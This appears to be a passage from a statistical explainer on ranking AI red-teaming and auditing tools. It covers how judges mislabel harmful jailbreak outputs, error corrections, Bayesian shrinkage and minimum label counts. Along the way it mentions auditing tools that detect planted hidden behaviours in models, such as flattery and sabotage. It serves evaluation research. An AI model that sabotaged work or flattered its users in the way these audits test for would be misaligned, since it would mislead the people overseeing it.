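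When harm is this rare, overall agreement is a poor measure of an evaluator. OpenAI Moderation agreed with the human labels on 92% of the outputs while missing almost three quarters of the harmful ones. An evaluator that labeled every output harmless would have agreed on 95%. OpenAI Moderation's overall success rate of 5.6% is close to the human figure of 4.6% only because its misses offset most of its false alarms.

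Two evaluators ranked Llama 2 and Llama 3 in opposite orders. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 2 look more vulnerable, although the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI Moderation made Llama 3 look more vulnerable, and that difference was significant. The human labels showed almost no difference between the models.

Both results come from errors that affected one model more than the other. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 harmful outputs, mostly fake news and fake reviews, but only 5 of Llama 2's 22. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's responses, 32 of which were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. It checks only the response, so it can flag a refusal that mentions a bomb.

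Large differences were still clear despite these errors. With every evaluator, the measured success rate of a second attack was 58 to 91 percentage points higher than that of the attack in the table, depending on the evaluator and the model. A ranking with gaps that large doesn't need very accurate labels, but the gaps at the top of most leaderboards are much smaller.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. When one judge scored outputs from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as harmful, and 1.3% if only a 5 did. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 did not define harm. Without a definition, nobody can tell whether an evaluator made a mistake or applied a different standard.

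### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

A common response to unreliable judges is to use several and take a majority vote. This works well if they make different mistakes, but language models often make the same ones. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

The denominator is the design effect used earlier for repeated audits of the same hidden behaviours. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, so they are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would be expected to produce less than one such item. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent ones.

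*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Varying the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors. Ignoring these errors can make a difference look significant when it isn't. In one example with 1,000 votes, a test that treated every vote as independent gave a difference of 2.03 standard errors, just above the usual cutoff of 1.96. Counting each compared pair of answers once gave 1.52.

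*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses human labels to confirm that safety judges can be unanimous and wrong. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost completely with each other but not with the humans. The paper also reports how accurate three of the judges were on outputs that all the other judges got wrong. These three were right about 51% to 59% of the time overall but only 17% to 30% of the time on those outputs.

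Disagreement between judges can still help decide which outputs a human should check. Someone who checked only the 112 disputed outputs would have found 39 of the 48 harmful outputs in the study by Wan and colleagues. But they would also need to check a few undisputed outputs at random, because disagreement can't reveal a mistake that every judge makes.

### Undoing known errors

Human labels for some of the cases show how often the judge is wrong, and this can be used to correct its other labels. The oldest method is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen proposed in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It solves the formula for the observed rate to find the true one:

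true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.65 + 0.6 − 1)/0.5 = 0.50 for tool A and (0.58 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8 = 0.60 for tool B. Both values are correct, and tool B again ranks above tool A.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the correction to model judges, and adds confidence intervals and a way to divide the human labels between estimating sensitivity and estimating specificity. But the correction requires good estimates of both, and separate estimates for each tool if the judge's sensitivity or specificity varies between tools.

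Estimating the judge's error rates once and using them for every tool saves labels but cannot correct a wrong order, because it puts every observed rate through the same formula and divides all the differences by J. With an average specificity of 0.75, the corrected rates would be 0.62 for tool A and 0.51 for tool B, so the wrong gap would grow from 7 points to 11.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same failure in real data. On a set of biology questions, one language model was truly 4.8 points more accurate than another, but a judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. The shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was about 0.38 for the less accurate model and 0.09 for the more accurate one, so it could barely tell the more accurate model's right answers from its wrong ones.

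Separate corrections avoid this bias but can be very imprecise. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance as

variance = [q(1 − q)/n + sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) × p²/m + specificity × (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)²/r] / J²

Here q is the observed rate on n judge-labelled cases, p is the corrected rate, and m and r are the numbers of right and wrong answers among the cases that humans checked. The last two terms are the variance added by estimating the judge's error rates. A poor judge increases the variance further because the sum in the brackets is divided by J². At a J of 0.5, the variance is four times that sum.

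Edwards and colleagues illustrate this with HIV tests of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, of whom 5.3% tested positive. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but the standard error rises from about 1.5 percentage points to 3.7, mainly because the specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV. In Crayton's experiment, 48 reference labels per prompt gave a corrected difference of 3.2 points with a 95% interval from −14.6 to 19.7, which is too wide to be useful.

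The corrected rate can even be an impossible value. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a case where the specificity came from three labels and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. Impossible rates are especially likely for red-team tools that rarely succeed, because a small error in the specificity can exceed the whole success rate.

### A few human labels and many judge labels

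Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. It measures how far off the judge's average is on the cases that humans checked, and adjusts its average on the other cases by that amount:

corrected rate = judge's rate on unchecked cases + (human rate − judge's rate on checked cases)

For example, suppose the judge marks tool A right on 65% of 1,000 cases that humans haven't checked. On 50 cases that humans have checked, the judge marks it right on 32 (64%) and the humans on 25 (50%). The judge's rate is 14 points higher than the humans' on the checked cases, so the corrected rate is 65% minus 14 points, or 51%.

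A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's labels less weight when they predict the human ones poorly. If the judge is useless, the weight falls to about zero and the estimate is the average of the human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples even the basic method has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction.

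The table uses their formulas and the one from Edwards and colleagues to compare the methods for tools A and B. Each tool has 1,000 judge labels and 50 human labels on separate cases. The last column is a normal approximation.

| Method | Tool A: average estimate | Standard error | Tool B: average estimate | Standard error | Chance of ranking B above A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge labels alone | 0.65 | 0.015 | 0.58 | 0.016 | under 0.1% |
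| Human labels alone | 0.50 | 0.071 | 0.60 | 0.069 | 84% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.50 | 0.119 | 0.60 | 0.057 | 78% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.50 | 0.069 | 0.60 | 0.047 | 88% |
| PPI++ | 0.50 | 0.061 | 0.60 | 0.044 | 91% |

Using the judge's labels alone gives the most precise estimates but almost always ranks the tools in the wrong order. The Rogan-Gladen correction does worse here than using only the human labels, because the judge is poor at assessing tool A. PPI++ does best, but most of its improvement over the judge's labels alone comes from the 50 human labels.

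Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, presents *evalstats*, a free software package that makes these corrections automatically. It estimates how many human labels the combined data are worth. With h human labels out of N cases in total, and a correlation of c between the judge's labels and the human ones,

effective number of human labels = h / (1 − c² × (1 − h/N))

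If the 25 labels per tool in the running example came from humans, and the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 labelled another 1,000 cases per tool, c² would be about 0.5. Each tool would then have the equivalent of about 49 human labels, and reliability would rise from 0.41 to about 0.57. Even unlimited judge labels would only double the effective number of human labels, to about 50.

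Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using when c² is at least 0.4, where it makes the human labels as useful as about 1.5 times as many. Below 0.2, there is little or no gain. The package doesn't apply the correction with fewer than 15 human labels per condition, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. For twenty tools, the minimum is 300 human labels and the recommendation is at least 600. The running example has 500.

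A judge that agrees closely with humans can still need the correction. In one of Arawjo's simulated cases, a judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 with the human labels. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and researchers often describe values above 0.8 as almost perfect. Tests on the judge's raw labels still found a difference between equally good conditions about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%, because the judge's errors favoured one condition.

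Another of Arawjo's examples, also with invented data, shows how a judge can hide an improvement. A new version of a program for practising job interviews gave users better but shorter feedback, and the judge favoured long answers. Although the judge agreed closely with human ratings, its raw scores showed no difference between the versions. After correction with 15 human labels per version, the new version scored 1.43 points higher out of 25, close to the 1.5 points built into the data.

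These methods require humans to check a random sample of cases. User complaints, confirmed incidents and outputs that a judge has flagged aren't random samples, so the labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* can't be used to correct a success rate in this way. Developers who use the human labels to improve the judge also need a new set of labelled cases for the correction, since the judge will make fewer mistakes on the old cases than on others.

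A small sample may also contain none of the judge's mistakes. If the judge and the humans agree on all 30 checked cases, the method treats the judge as perfect, even though an error rate of almost 10% is compatible with that result. Arawjo suggests adding two invented errors per condition, one in each direction, so that the calculation allows for some disagreement.

Fiedler's biology example shows that the correction can be inaccurate even with separate human labels for each model. PPI++ put the better model ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its 95% interval didn't include the true difference. On mathematics questions, where the judge was better and the two models were almost equal, PPI++ estimated a difference close to zero, while the raw labels and the shared correction both wrongly showed one model clearly ahead.

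### Estimating each grader's bias

The AI Security Institute takes a different approach, which estimates the graders' biases and the quality of what they grade at the same time. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, explain the statistical model behind it. Applied to safety tools, it would be roughly

grade = overall average + grader's leniency + tool's quality + grader's bias towards that tool

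The model converts grades on an underlying scale into probabilities of each possible verdict. It estimates all the terms together and gives a range of plausible values for each.

Separating leniency from bias towards particular tools matters because leniency alone doesn't change a ranking if every grader labels every tool. If different graders label different tools, a tool can come first because its grader was lenient, but the model can correct for this when the graders have enough cases in common. In an example with simulated data, Dubois and colleagues found that a standard measure of agreement between graders was below zero. Agreement was much higher once they removed each grader's average leniency, so most of the disagreement came from some graders being stricter than others.

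Bias towards a particular tool is harder to estimate, because estimating it requires human grades for that tool. Without them, we can't tell whether a judge favours the tool or the tool deserves its grades. The model can show that two judges treat a tool differently, but somebody has to decide whose grades to use as the standard.

That standard is usually a set of human labels, which both this model and the corrections treat as the truth. If the human labellers make the same mistake as the judge, such as accepting a tool's plausible but false report, the mistake stays in the corrected ranking.

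## How does Bayesian shrinkage correct the scores?

Shrinkage moves each tool's observed score towards the average of its group, and moves it further when the tool has fewer labels. This makes scores based on many labels comparable with scores based on few, and can remove much of the luck from the top score. How well it works depends on the prior, which is the spread of true hit rates we assume before looking at a tool's own labels.

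### Adding imaginary labels

In the running example, the prior is the beta distribution with a = 21.9 and b = 14.6, and a tool's shrunk score is its expected true hit rate after x right answers in n cases:

shrunk score = (x + a)/(n + a + b)

Bayesian shrinkage adds 36.5 imaginary labels to every tool's record, 21.9 right and 14.6 wrong, and then computes the score as usual. A tool with no real labels gets 0.60, and the imaginary labels matter less as real ones accumulate. Three real labels make up 8% of the total, while 200 make up 85%. These percentages are also the reliabilities of records with 3 and 200 labels.

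The table applies the rule to three records.

| Record | Observed score | Calculation | Shrunk score | Chance that the true hit rate is above 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 24.9/39.5 | 0.63 | 18% |
| 21 of 25 | 0.84 | 42.9/61.5 | 0.70 | 50% |
| 150 of 200 | 0.75 | 171.9/236.5 | 0.73 | 82% |

Shrinkage reverses the order of the three tools. Three right answers in a row are weak evidence, because even an average tool would get them about one time in five. The tool with 150 right answers out of 200 has the lowest observed score, but it is the only one whose true score is probably above 0.70.

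The rule gives a distribution of the tool's possible hit rates as well as a single estimate, and the last column is based on that distribution. After the labels come in, it is a beta distribution with x + a in place of a and n − x + b in place of b. A company that requires a hit rate of at least 0.70 can then find the chance that a tool meets the requirement.

When all the tools have equally long records, shrinkage changes the scores but not their order, because it reduces every score's distance from the average by the same proportion.

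### Eighteen baseball players

We know the prior in the running example because we invented it. On a real leaderboard nobody does, and it may seem safer to leave each score alone. But in 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein published a rule that beats the raw scores without any knowledge of the prior. It starts from a guess for each quantity and measures everything in standard errors:

estimate = guess + (1 − (k − 2)/S) × (score − guess)

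Here k is the number of quantities and S is the sum of the squared differences between the scores and the guesses. When S is small, the rule moves the scores much of the way to the guesses. Bad guesses make S large, so the scores hardly move and the guesses do little damage.

For three or more quantities with normally distributed errors, the James-Stein rule always has a smaller expected total squared error than the raw scores, whatever the true values are and even if the quantities are unrelated. For twenty quantities, each with an error variance of 1, the raw scores have an expected total of 20. The James-Stein rule's expected total is only 2 if the guesses it shrinks the scores toward are all right, and slightly under 20 if they are far off. The guarantee covers only the total, so the estimate for an unusual quantity can get worse.

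The best-known demonstration is in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975). They took 18 major league baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season and tried to predict their batting averages for the rest of it. A batting average is the share of attempts that end in a hit, so it works like a tool's observed score. They built the sample around Roberto Clemente, who was hitting 0.400, because they wanted at least one exceptional player, the hardest case for shrinkage.

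Efron and Morris used the players' own average as the common guess, which changes k − 2 to k − 3. They estimated that luck accounted for 79% of the variation in the early scores, so they kept only 21% of each player's distance from the average. These players' scores from 45 attempts were about half as reliable as the twenty auditing tools' scores from 25 labels.

On a scale where each score has a standard error of 1, the raw averages had a total squared error of 17.56, close to the 18 expected from luck. The shrunk averages had a total of 5.01 and were closer to the truth for 15 of the 18 players. Clemente was one of the three exceptions. His raw average was 0.400, his shrunk average was 0.290, and he went on to hit 0.346, so the two averages were wrong by almost the same amount.

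Like the best single guesses in the running example, the shrunk averages understated the real spread. They ran from 0.239 to 0.290, while the players' later averages ran from 0.200 to 0.346.

All 18 players had batted equally often, so shrinkage didn't change their order. In another example, Efron and Morris estimated how common the infection toxoplasmosis was in 36 cities in El Salvador, where the sample sizes differed. The city with the highest raw rate had 29% more cases than expected for its residents' ages, but with a standard error of 30 points. Its estimate shrank to 3.5%, which put it twelfth. The city just below it had 21% more cases than expected, with a standard error of 4 points. Its estimate shrank only to 19%, which moved it to the top.

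### Estimating the prior from the tools

Most shrinkage in practice takes the prior from the scores themselves, an approach called empirical Bayes. When all tools have n labels, the calculation has three steps:

1. Find the average score m and the variance of the scores.
2. Subtract the variance that luck would produce, m(1 − m)/n, and multiply the rest by n/(n − 1). This estimates the variance of the true hit rates.
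3. Divide m(1 − m) by that variance and subtract 1, which gives a + b. Then a is m times this sum.

If the scores in the running example vary exactly as much as expected, their average is 0.60 and their variance is 0.0157. Luck accounts for 0.0096 of that variance, and the remainder gives a true variance of 0.0064. Dividing 0.24 by 0.0064 and subtracting 1 gives 36.5, the number of imaginary labels we started with. When records differ in length, a computer can instead search for the values of a and b that make the observed records most probable.

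The weak point is the variance in step 2, because with few tools the spread of their scores depends partly on luck. Reliability estimates for the twenty tools can therefore easily range from 0 to 0.61. If the group average is 0.60, a tool with 21 right answers out of 25 could get a shrunk score anywhere from 0.60 to 0.75, depending on the other tools' luck.

On about one in ten leaderboards like this one, the scores vary no more than they would by luck alone, so the estimated variance of the true hit rates is zero or negative. The method then gives every tool the same score. With only five tools, this would happen about a third of the time.

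A formula from Efron and Morris gives the accuracy this loses on average. With a known normal prior, shrinkage reduces the mean squared error by a fraction equal to 1 minus the reliability. With k tools, the James-Stein rule achieves (k − 2)/k of that reduction, or (k − 3)/k if it also has to estimate the group average. The table uses the second fraction and the numbers from the running example.

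| Method | Share of mean squared error removed | Typical error of one score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0% | 0.097 |
| Shrinkage, prior estimated from 5 tools | 24% | 0.084 |
| Shrinkage, prior estimated from 20 tools | 50% | 0.068 |
| Shrinkage, prior known | 59% | 0.062 |

Twenty tools give most of the benefit, five give less than half, and three give none. The four attack services in GreyZone would be a very weak basis for a prior. Someone ranking so few tools could instead take the spread from earlier leaderboards of similar tools, or repeat the calculation with several plausible priors and see whether the order changes. A fully Bayesian analysis does something similar automatically by giving a and b their own prior and averaging over the values that fit the data.

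### Including the cases in the model

The beta-binomial rule treats a tool's labels as interchangeable, but some hidden behaviours are much harder to find than others. A hierarchical model estimates the effects of tools, behaviours and audited models at the same time. For auditing tools it could be

log-odds of success = overall level + tool + behaviour + audited model + tool's fit with that behaviour

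The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. Using this scale keeps every predicted chance of success between 0 and 1. The model estimates a separate spread for each kind of effect and shrinks effects more when their spread is smaller. If behaviours differ greatly and tools only slightly, it will shrink the tools' effects much more than the behaviours'.

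Bayesian shrinkage can correct for some tools being tested on harder cases. Suppose most tools find planted flattery 90% of the time and planted sabotage 30% of the time. Tool A is tested on 15 flattery cases and 5 sabotage cases, and gets 14 of the 20 right (0.70). Tool B is tested on 5 flattery cases and 15 sabotage cases, and gets 12 right (0.60). An average tool would have scored 0.75 on A's cases and 0.45 on B's, so B is probably the better tool. This correction requires enough labels from other tools to estimate how hard each behaviour is to find, which user votes and incident reports may not provide.

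*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides a framework and free software for models of this kind, designed for AI tests with a nested structure and few results, sometimes fewer than 20 per test. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues also want safety decisions to rest on probabilities instead of single scores. If the alarm threshold for a dangerous skill is 25%, it makes little sense to treat a score of 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as a risk.

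The announcement of the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* describes three trials on public benchmarks. One compared a language model's results across benchmarks of different sizes. The hierarchical model could use all the data, whereas the usual paired tests would have required padding some results or discarding others. Another trial compared two language models and found differences similar to those from ordinary tests, with more detail about their uncertainty. The third used GAIA, a set of tasks for AI agents, where many tasks were either always or never solved. A beta-binomial model fitted these results better than one that treated every attempt as independent.

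Nobody knows the true success rates in these trials, so they can't show how much error the method removes. A better test starts with a large set of labels, hides most of them, and compares the estimates with the full results. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, did this for four small language models on question-answering datasets, where the aim was to estimate a model's accuracy on each topic. They combined two sources:

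estimate = w × observed score + (1 − w) × prediction from known features, where w = A/(A + sampling variance)

A measures how far the true accuracies tend to be from the predictions. The formula is the same as the earlier shrinkage formula, except that it uses a prediction for each topic instead of the group average. The features included the topic's description, which language model was answering and how confident that model was.

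Over 1,000 repeated samples, the combined estimates had a mean squared error about 30% lower than the raw averages and 20% lower than the predictions alone. Their 95% intervals were about 20% narrower, and on most datasets they contained the true value at least 90% of the time. But on text-generation tasks from the benchmark BIG-bench, where the raw averages were already precise and the predictions were poor, the combined estimates had an error 60% higher than the raw averages.

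More recently, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, estimated the accuracy of the language model Phi-4 on 34 types of task, with about 27 labels for each type. The raw scores had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points. Shrinking them towards their overall average hardly reduced this error, probably because accuracy varied so much between tasks that the average was a poor guide to any one of them.

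Extra information about the tasks helped much more. When Kawano and colleagues used the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly, and grouped related task types, the error fell to 5.9 points. Weaker information helped less, and its value was hard to predict. The answers of a mathematics model and a small general model predicted about equally well whether Phi-4 would get a question right (correlations of 0.31 and 0.33). But for whole task types, the general model's answers reduced the error to 7.2 points and the mathematics model's only to 7.8, because the mathematics model was good at mathematics but poor at following instructions.

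The same team then used 68,371 human ratings of chatbot responses, divided into 63 combinations of chatbot and conversation type. With a tenth of the ratings, the best method cut the typical error from 2.5 to 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Grouping the combinations by chatbot improved the estimates when the only extra information was a model judge's score, but made them worse when the method also used details of the conversations. An evaluator therefore has to check which version works on their own data. Kawano and colleagues do this by fitting each version to four fifths of the labels and testing it on the rest, correcting for luck in the test labels.

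Shrinkage can't correct for a biased sample. When Kawano and colleagues sampled user-rejected responses about twice as often as others, their estimates were too low, and adding more labels did not bring them closer to the truth. A ranking based on user complaints would have the same problem, even after shrinkage.

### A wide field with a close race at the top

The strongest evidence against relying on a simple prior is a simulation by Xu and colleagues based on SWE-bench Verified. Shrinking scores with a beta-binomial prior fitted to all 173 entries removed only about 22% of the average overstatement in the winner's score, while their bootstrap removed 85%.

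The difference in accuracy for any single score was smaller. The winner's score had a typical error of 1.75 percentage points with shrinkage and 1.55 with the bootstrap. The two methods were equally accurate for second place. Shrinkage did not remove the winner's curse.

This is probably because the prior describes the whole field, where entries range from very weak to very strong. Suppose the true success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points around an average of 50%, and each score has a standard error of 1.8 points. Reliability is then above 0.99, and shrinkage lowers a leader's score of 79% by only about 0.2 points. But suppose the best entries form a cluster with true rates around 77% and a standard deviation of only 1 point. Within that cluster, reliability is about 0.23, and shrinkage should lower the same score by about 1.5 points.

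A result called Tweedie's formula, which Gu and Koenker (2020), in *Invidious Comparisons*, use as a starting point, makes the reason more precise. For normally distributed errors,

best estimate = score + sampling variance × f′(score)/f(score)

where f is the density of observed scores, or how common each score is, and f′ is its slope. If scores slightly below a tool's own are much more common than scores slightly above it, the tool is more likely to be a lucky one from below than an unlucky one from above, and its estimate should fall a long way. At the top of a crowded leaderboard, the density drops steeply. A smooth curve fitted to the whole field slopes gently there and misses the drop.

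A better prior would need to allow for clusters. Gu and Koenker recommend one that assumes no particular shape. A computer finds the distribution of true values that makes the observed scores most probable, and this distribution always consists of a limited number of separate values, each with a weight. *In-season prediction of batting averages* (2008) tested a similar flexible method on baseball players. The method partly separated players with very low early averages from the rest, and didn't pull them strongly towards the overall average.

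Flexible priors need many tools, however, and twenty would give only a rough idea of the prior's shape. Fitting an ordinary prior to just the ten highest scores would make the shrunk scores too high, because those tools are in the top ten partly through good luck, which inflates their average. Grouping the tools by something other than their scores, such as the language model they use, avoids this problem if the groups are large enough.

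The failure should usually be milder for safety tools, because luck affects scores more when records are short. Suppose fifteen tools have a true hit rate of 0.30 and five have 0.70, with 25 labels each. The top tool should score about 0.81, and ordinary shrinkage lowers this to about 0.72, close to its true rate. But shrinkage also lowers the score of a good tool with average luck from 0.70 to 0.63, because the weak tools pull down the group average. A prior with two clusters would put both tools at about 0.70.

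### Is shrinkage unfair to a new tool?

The makers of a good new tool could object that shrinkage pulls its score toward those of mediocre tools. Suppose a new tool with a true hit rate of 0.85 joins the twenty auditing tools. On average, its shrunk score would be 0.70 after 25 labels, 0.78 after 100 and 0.83 after 400. The new tool is much better than the established tool that got 150 of 200 answers right, but it would need about 38 labels to overtake it.

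The objection is correct about this tool, but 25 labels are too few to identify such a tool. In the running example, fewer than one tool in a thousand has a true hit rate of 0.85 or more. Almost all the tools that get 21 of 25 right have lower true hit rates and were lucky. The average true hit rate among all tools with that result is 0.70. Scoring them all higher would help the rare excellent tool but mislead people about the others.

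That defence works only if the prior is right for the new tool. It may not be if the tool uses a much better language model than the older tools did, because their results are then weak evidence of how well the new one performs. One precaution is to limit how far shrinkage can move a score. Efron and Morris calculated that, with 18 players, the expected squared error for one exceptional player could be up to 4.6 times as large with the James-Stein rule as with his raw average. Limiting the shift to 0.68 standard errors reduced the worst case to 1.5 times and kept 80% of the rule's overall advantage.

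On the baseball data, this limit gave Clemente an estimate of 0.351, close to his later 0.346, but it raised the total error across all 18 players from 5.0 to about 5.8. A looser limit gave him 0.334 and reduced the total error to about 4.5. The best limit might be different for another set of players or tools.

Another way to protect outliers is to choose a prior with long tails, which gives very good and very bad tools a higher probability. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) does this to compare two classifiers on many datasets. It uses a Student distribution and estimates the length of its tails from the data. A score far from the rest then shrinks less than it would under a normal prior, but a tool that scores very high by luck also keeps more of its inflated score.

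The prior can also use known features of a tool, as in the work by Fogliato and colleagues. On AuditBench, the three scaffolded tools found about 54% of the behaviours on average, and the same tools without scaffolding found about 35%, so it would be reasonable to shrink a new scaffolded tool's score towards the average for scaffolded tools instead of the average for all tools. The choice matters when a tool has few labels. With 36.5 imaginary labels, a tool with 21 right answers out of 25 gets a shrunk score of 0.73 if similar tools average 0.65, and 0.67 if they average 0.55. But three scaffolded tools built by one team are weak evidence for such an average, so the prior would have to be fairly wide.

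Some features would predict well but be hard to defend. If tools from well-known companies tend to be better, a prior that used the maker's name would reduce the average error, but an unknown maker would need more labels than a famous one to reach the same rank with an equally good tool. Features of the tool itself, such as whether it can access a model's internal activity, are easier to justify because they concern how it works.

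### Which order is best?

Ranking tools by shrunk score, the best guess at each tool's true hit rate, doesn't always give the best order. Suppose two tools in the running example get 138 of 200 cases and 19 of 25 cases right. Their shrunk scores are 0.676 and 0.665, so the tool with 200 labels ranks slightly higher. But the best tenth of the group starts at a true hit rate of about 0.70, and the tool with 25 labels has a 28% chance of being above that, compared with 20% for the other. It also has a 14% chance of being below the group average of 0.60, compared with less than 1% for the tool with 200 labels.

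A company that can buy only one tool and wants to avoid a bad one should choose the tool with 200 labels. A laboratory looking for an outstanding tool to develop further might prefer the one with 25. Statisticians describe these preferences with a loss function, which specifies how bad each kind of mistake is. Gu and Koenker prove that when all scores are equally precise and have normal errors, ranking by expected value gives the same order as ranking by the chance of being in the top group. When precision varies, the order can depend on the loss function.

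The choice of ranking criterion can matter a great deal. In one of their examples, 85% of the units have a true value of −1, 10% have 0.5 and 5% have 5, and some measurements are much noisier than others. The task is to find the top 5% while keeping wrong picks to a tenth of the selection. Ranking by the chance that a unit's value is above zero, as in an ordinary significance test, found 39% of the top units, while ranking by the chance that a unit belongs to the top 5% found 69%. The significance test favoured units that were slightly above zero and precisely measured. A leaderboard that ranked auditing tools by the chance that they beat the default agent would likewise favour slightly better tools with long records over much better ones with short records.

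Even the best rule makes many mistakes when scores are noisy. Gu and Koenker calculated the error rate for picking the top tenth when the prior is known perfectly. At a reliability of 0.5, a little higher than in the running example, about 53% of the picks did not belong in the top tenth. When the real variation was five times as large as the luck, 30% still didn't. But half of the wrong picks at a reliability of 0.5 were near misses, within about half a standard deviation of the cutoff. For the auditing tools, that would be a difference of about 4 percentage points in the true hit rate.

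## How many labels should a tool have before it is ranked?

Many rankings leave out everyone with fewer than a set number of cases, which is a simpler way to handle short records than shrinkage. The right minimum depends on how reliable the ranking has to be and how much the tools differ. In practice most minimums are round numbers, and studies of hospital ratings suggest that they are often too low.

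### A minimum for a chosen reliability

In the running example, reliability is n/(a + b + n), with a + b = 36.5. Solving for n gives the number of labels each tool needs for a target reliability r:

n = (a + b) × r/(1 − r)

A reliability of 0.7 requires 86 labels per tool, and 0.9 requires 329. Thirty labels, a common minimum in statistics, would give only 0.45. The table shows what these numbers mean for a user of the ranking. Its last two columns are normal approximations.

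| Labels per tool | Reliability | Winner's curse for the best of twenty | Chance that a tool truly in the top quarter also scores in the top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 58% |
| 86 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 71% |
| 329 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 84% |

For twenty tools, 329 labels each makes 6,580 in total, almost as many as the human labels behind *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

The minimum depends heavily on how much the tools' true hit rates vary. A reliability of 0.7 would take 20 labels per tool if the standard deviation of those rates were 0.16 instead of 0.08, but 348 if it were 0.04. The minimum should therefore rise as a field matures and its tools become more alike.

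The number of labels needed also depends on how often tools succeed. *Reliability formula*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, assumes a given spread between hospitals in log-odds and converts it into a spread in rates. For the same spread in log-odds, rare outcomes need more cases. Red-team tools that succeed 5% of the time on average would need about 440 labels each for a reliability of 0.7, five times as many as tools that average 60%.

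Nobody knows a + b in advance, and an estimate from a first round of 25 labels per tool is so rough that the minimum for 0.7 could easily come out anywhere from 38 labels to infinity. Only separate cases count toward the minimum, so a tool's 896 runs on AuditBench may be worth only about 39 labels, which is too few if the minimum is 86.

### Minimums in use

Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, publishes hospital ratings. Quality Reporting Center's *Public Reporting Preview Help Guide* (2026) explains that a hospital with fewer than 25 eligible patients for a complication or readmission rate has too few "to reliably tell how well the hospital is performing". Medicare doesn't publish that hospital's rate but still includes its patients in the overall calculation. A leaderboard could likewise hide the scores of tools with too few labels but still use those labels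 to estimate the average and spread across all tools.

For two other Medicare measures, both of medical imaging, the minimum varies from 31 to 67 cases depending on the hospital's rate, presumably because luck matters most for rates near 50%. At that rate, about 67 cases give a 90% margin of error of 10 percentage points. This kind of minimum limits the error in each score but doesn't account for how far apart the hospitals' rates are.

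Some minimums have little to do with luck. The Vermont Department of Health's *2019 Hospital Report Card* (2020) lists protecting patients' health information as one reason for withholding small numbers. A leaderboard that copies its minimum from health care might therefore be using a threshold that was set to protect privacy.

Baseball sets a minimum for its batting title to prevent a part-time player from winning with a few lucky weeks. Major League Baseball's official rules require 3.1 plate appearances per scheduled team game, or 502 in a normal season. For the 18 players Efron and Morris studied, batting averages had a reliability of about 0.21 after 45 at-bats. The same calculation gives about 0.73 for a player who just qualifies, who would have roughly 450 at-bats.

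Baseball's rules make an exception for a player who has too few plate appearances but would still have the highest average if each missing appearance counted as a failure. Tony Gwynn won the National League batting title this way in 1996, when he was four appearances short. For safety tools, this exception would help only those close to the minimum. With a minimum of 25 labels, a tool with 3 right answers out of 3 would have 22 wrong answers added and score 0.12.

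Arena adds a public model to its chatbot leaderboard once the model's rating has stabilised, after at least 1,000 votes and usually more, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (last updated in April 2026). Arena's reply to critics, *Our response*, mentions an earlier minimum of 2,000 votes.

A stable rating can still be too imprecise to separate close competitors. In one example from the reply, a model submitted twice received ratings of 1069 and 1054, each with a margin of error of around 20 points or more. On this scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of votes. By a rough calculation, 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents leave a margin of error of about 22 points.

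Medicare's former payment scheme for doctors had one of the few rules that explicitly vary the minimum number of cases for reliability. *Reliability of measures*, in the online code of US federal regulations (eCFR), sets the minimum at 20 cases for most measures, but 125 for a spending measure and 200 for hospital readmissions.

| Ranking | Minimum | What happens below the minimum |
|---|---|---|
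| Medicare hospital complications and readmissions | 25 patients | The rate is hidden but counts in the overall calculation |
| Medicare patient surveys | 100 surveys | No star rating |
| Medicare hospital infections | One predicted infection | No infection ratio |
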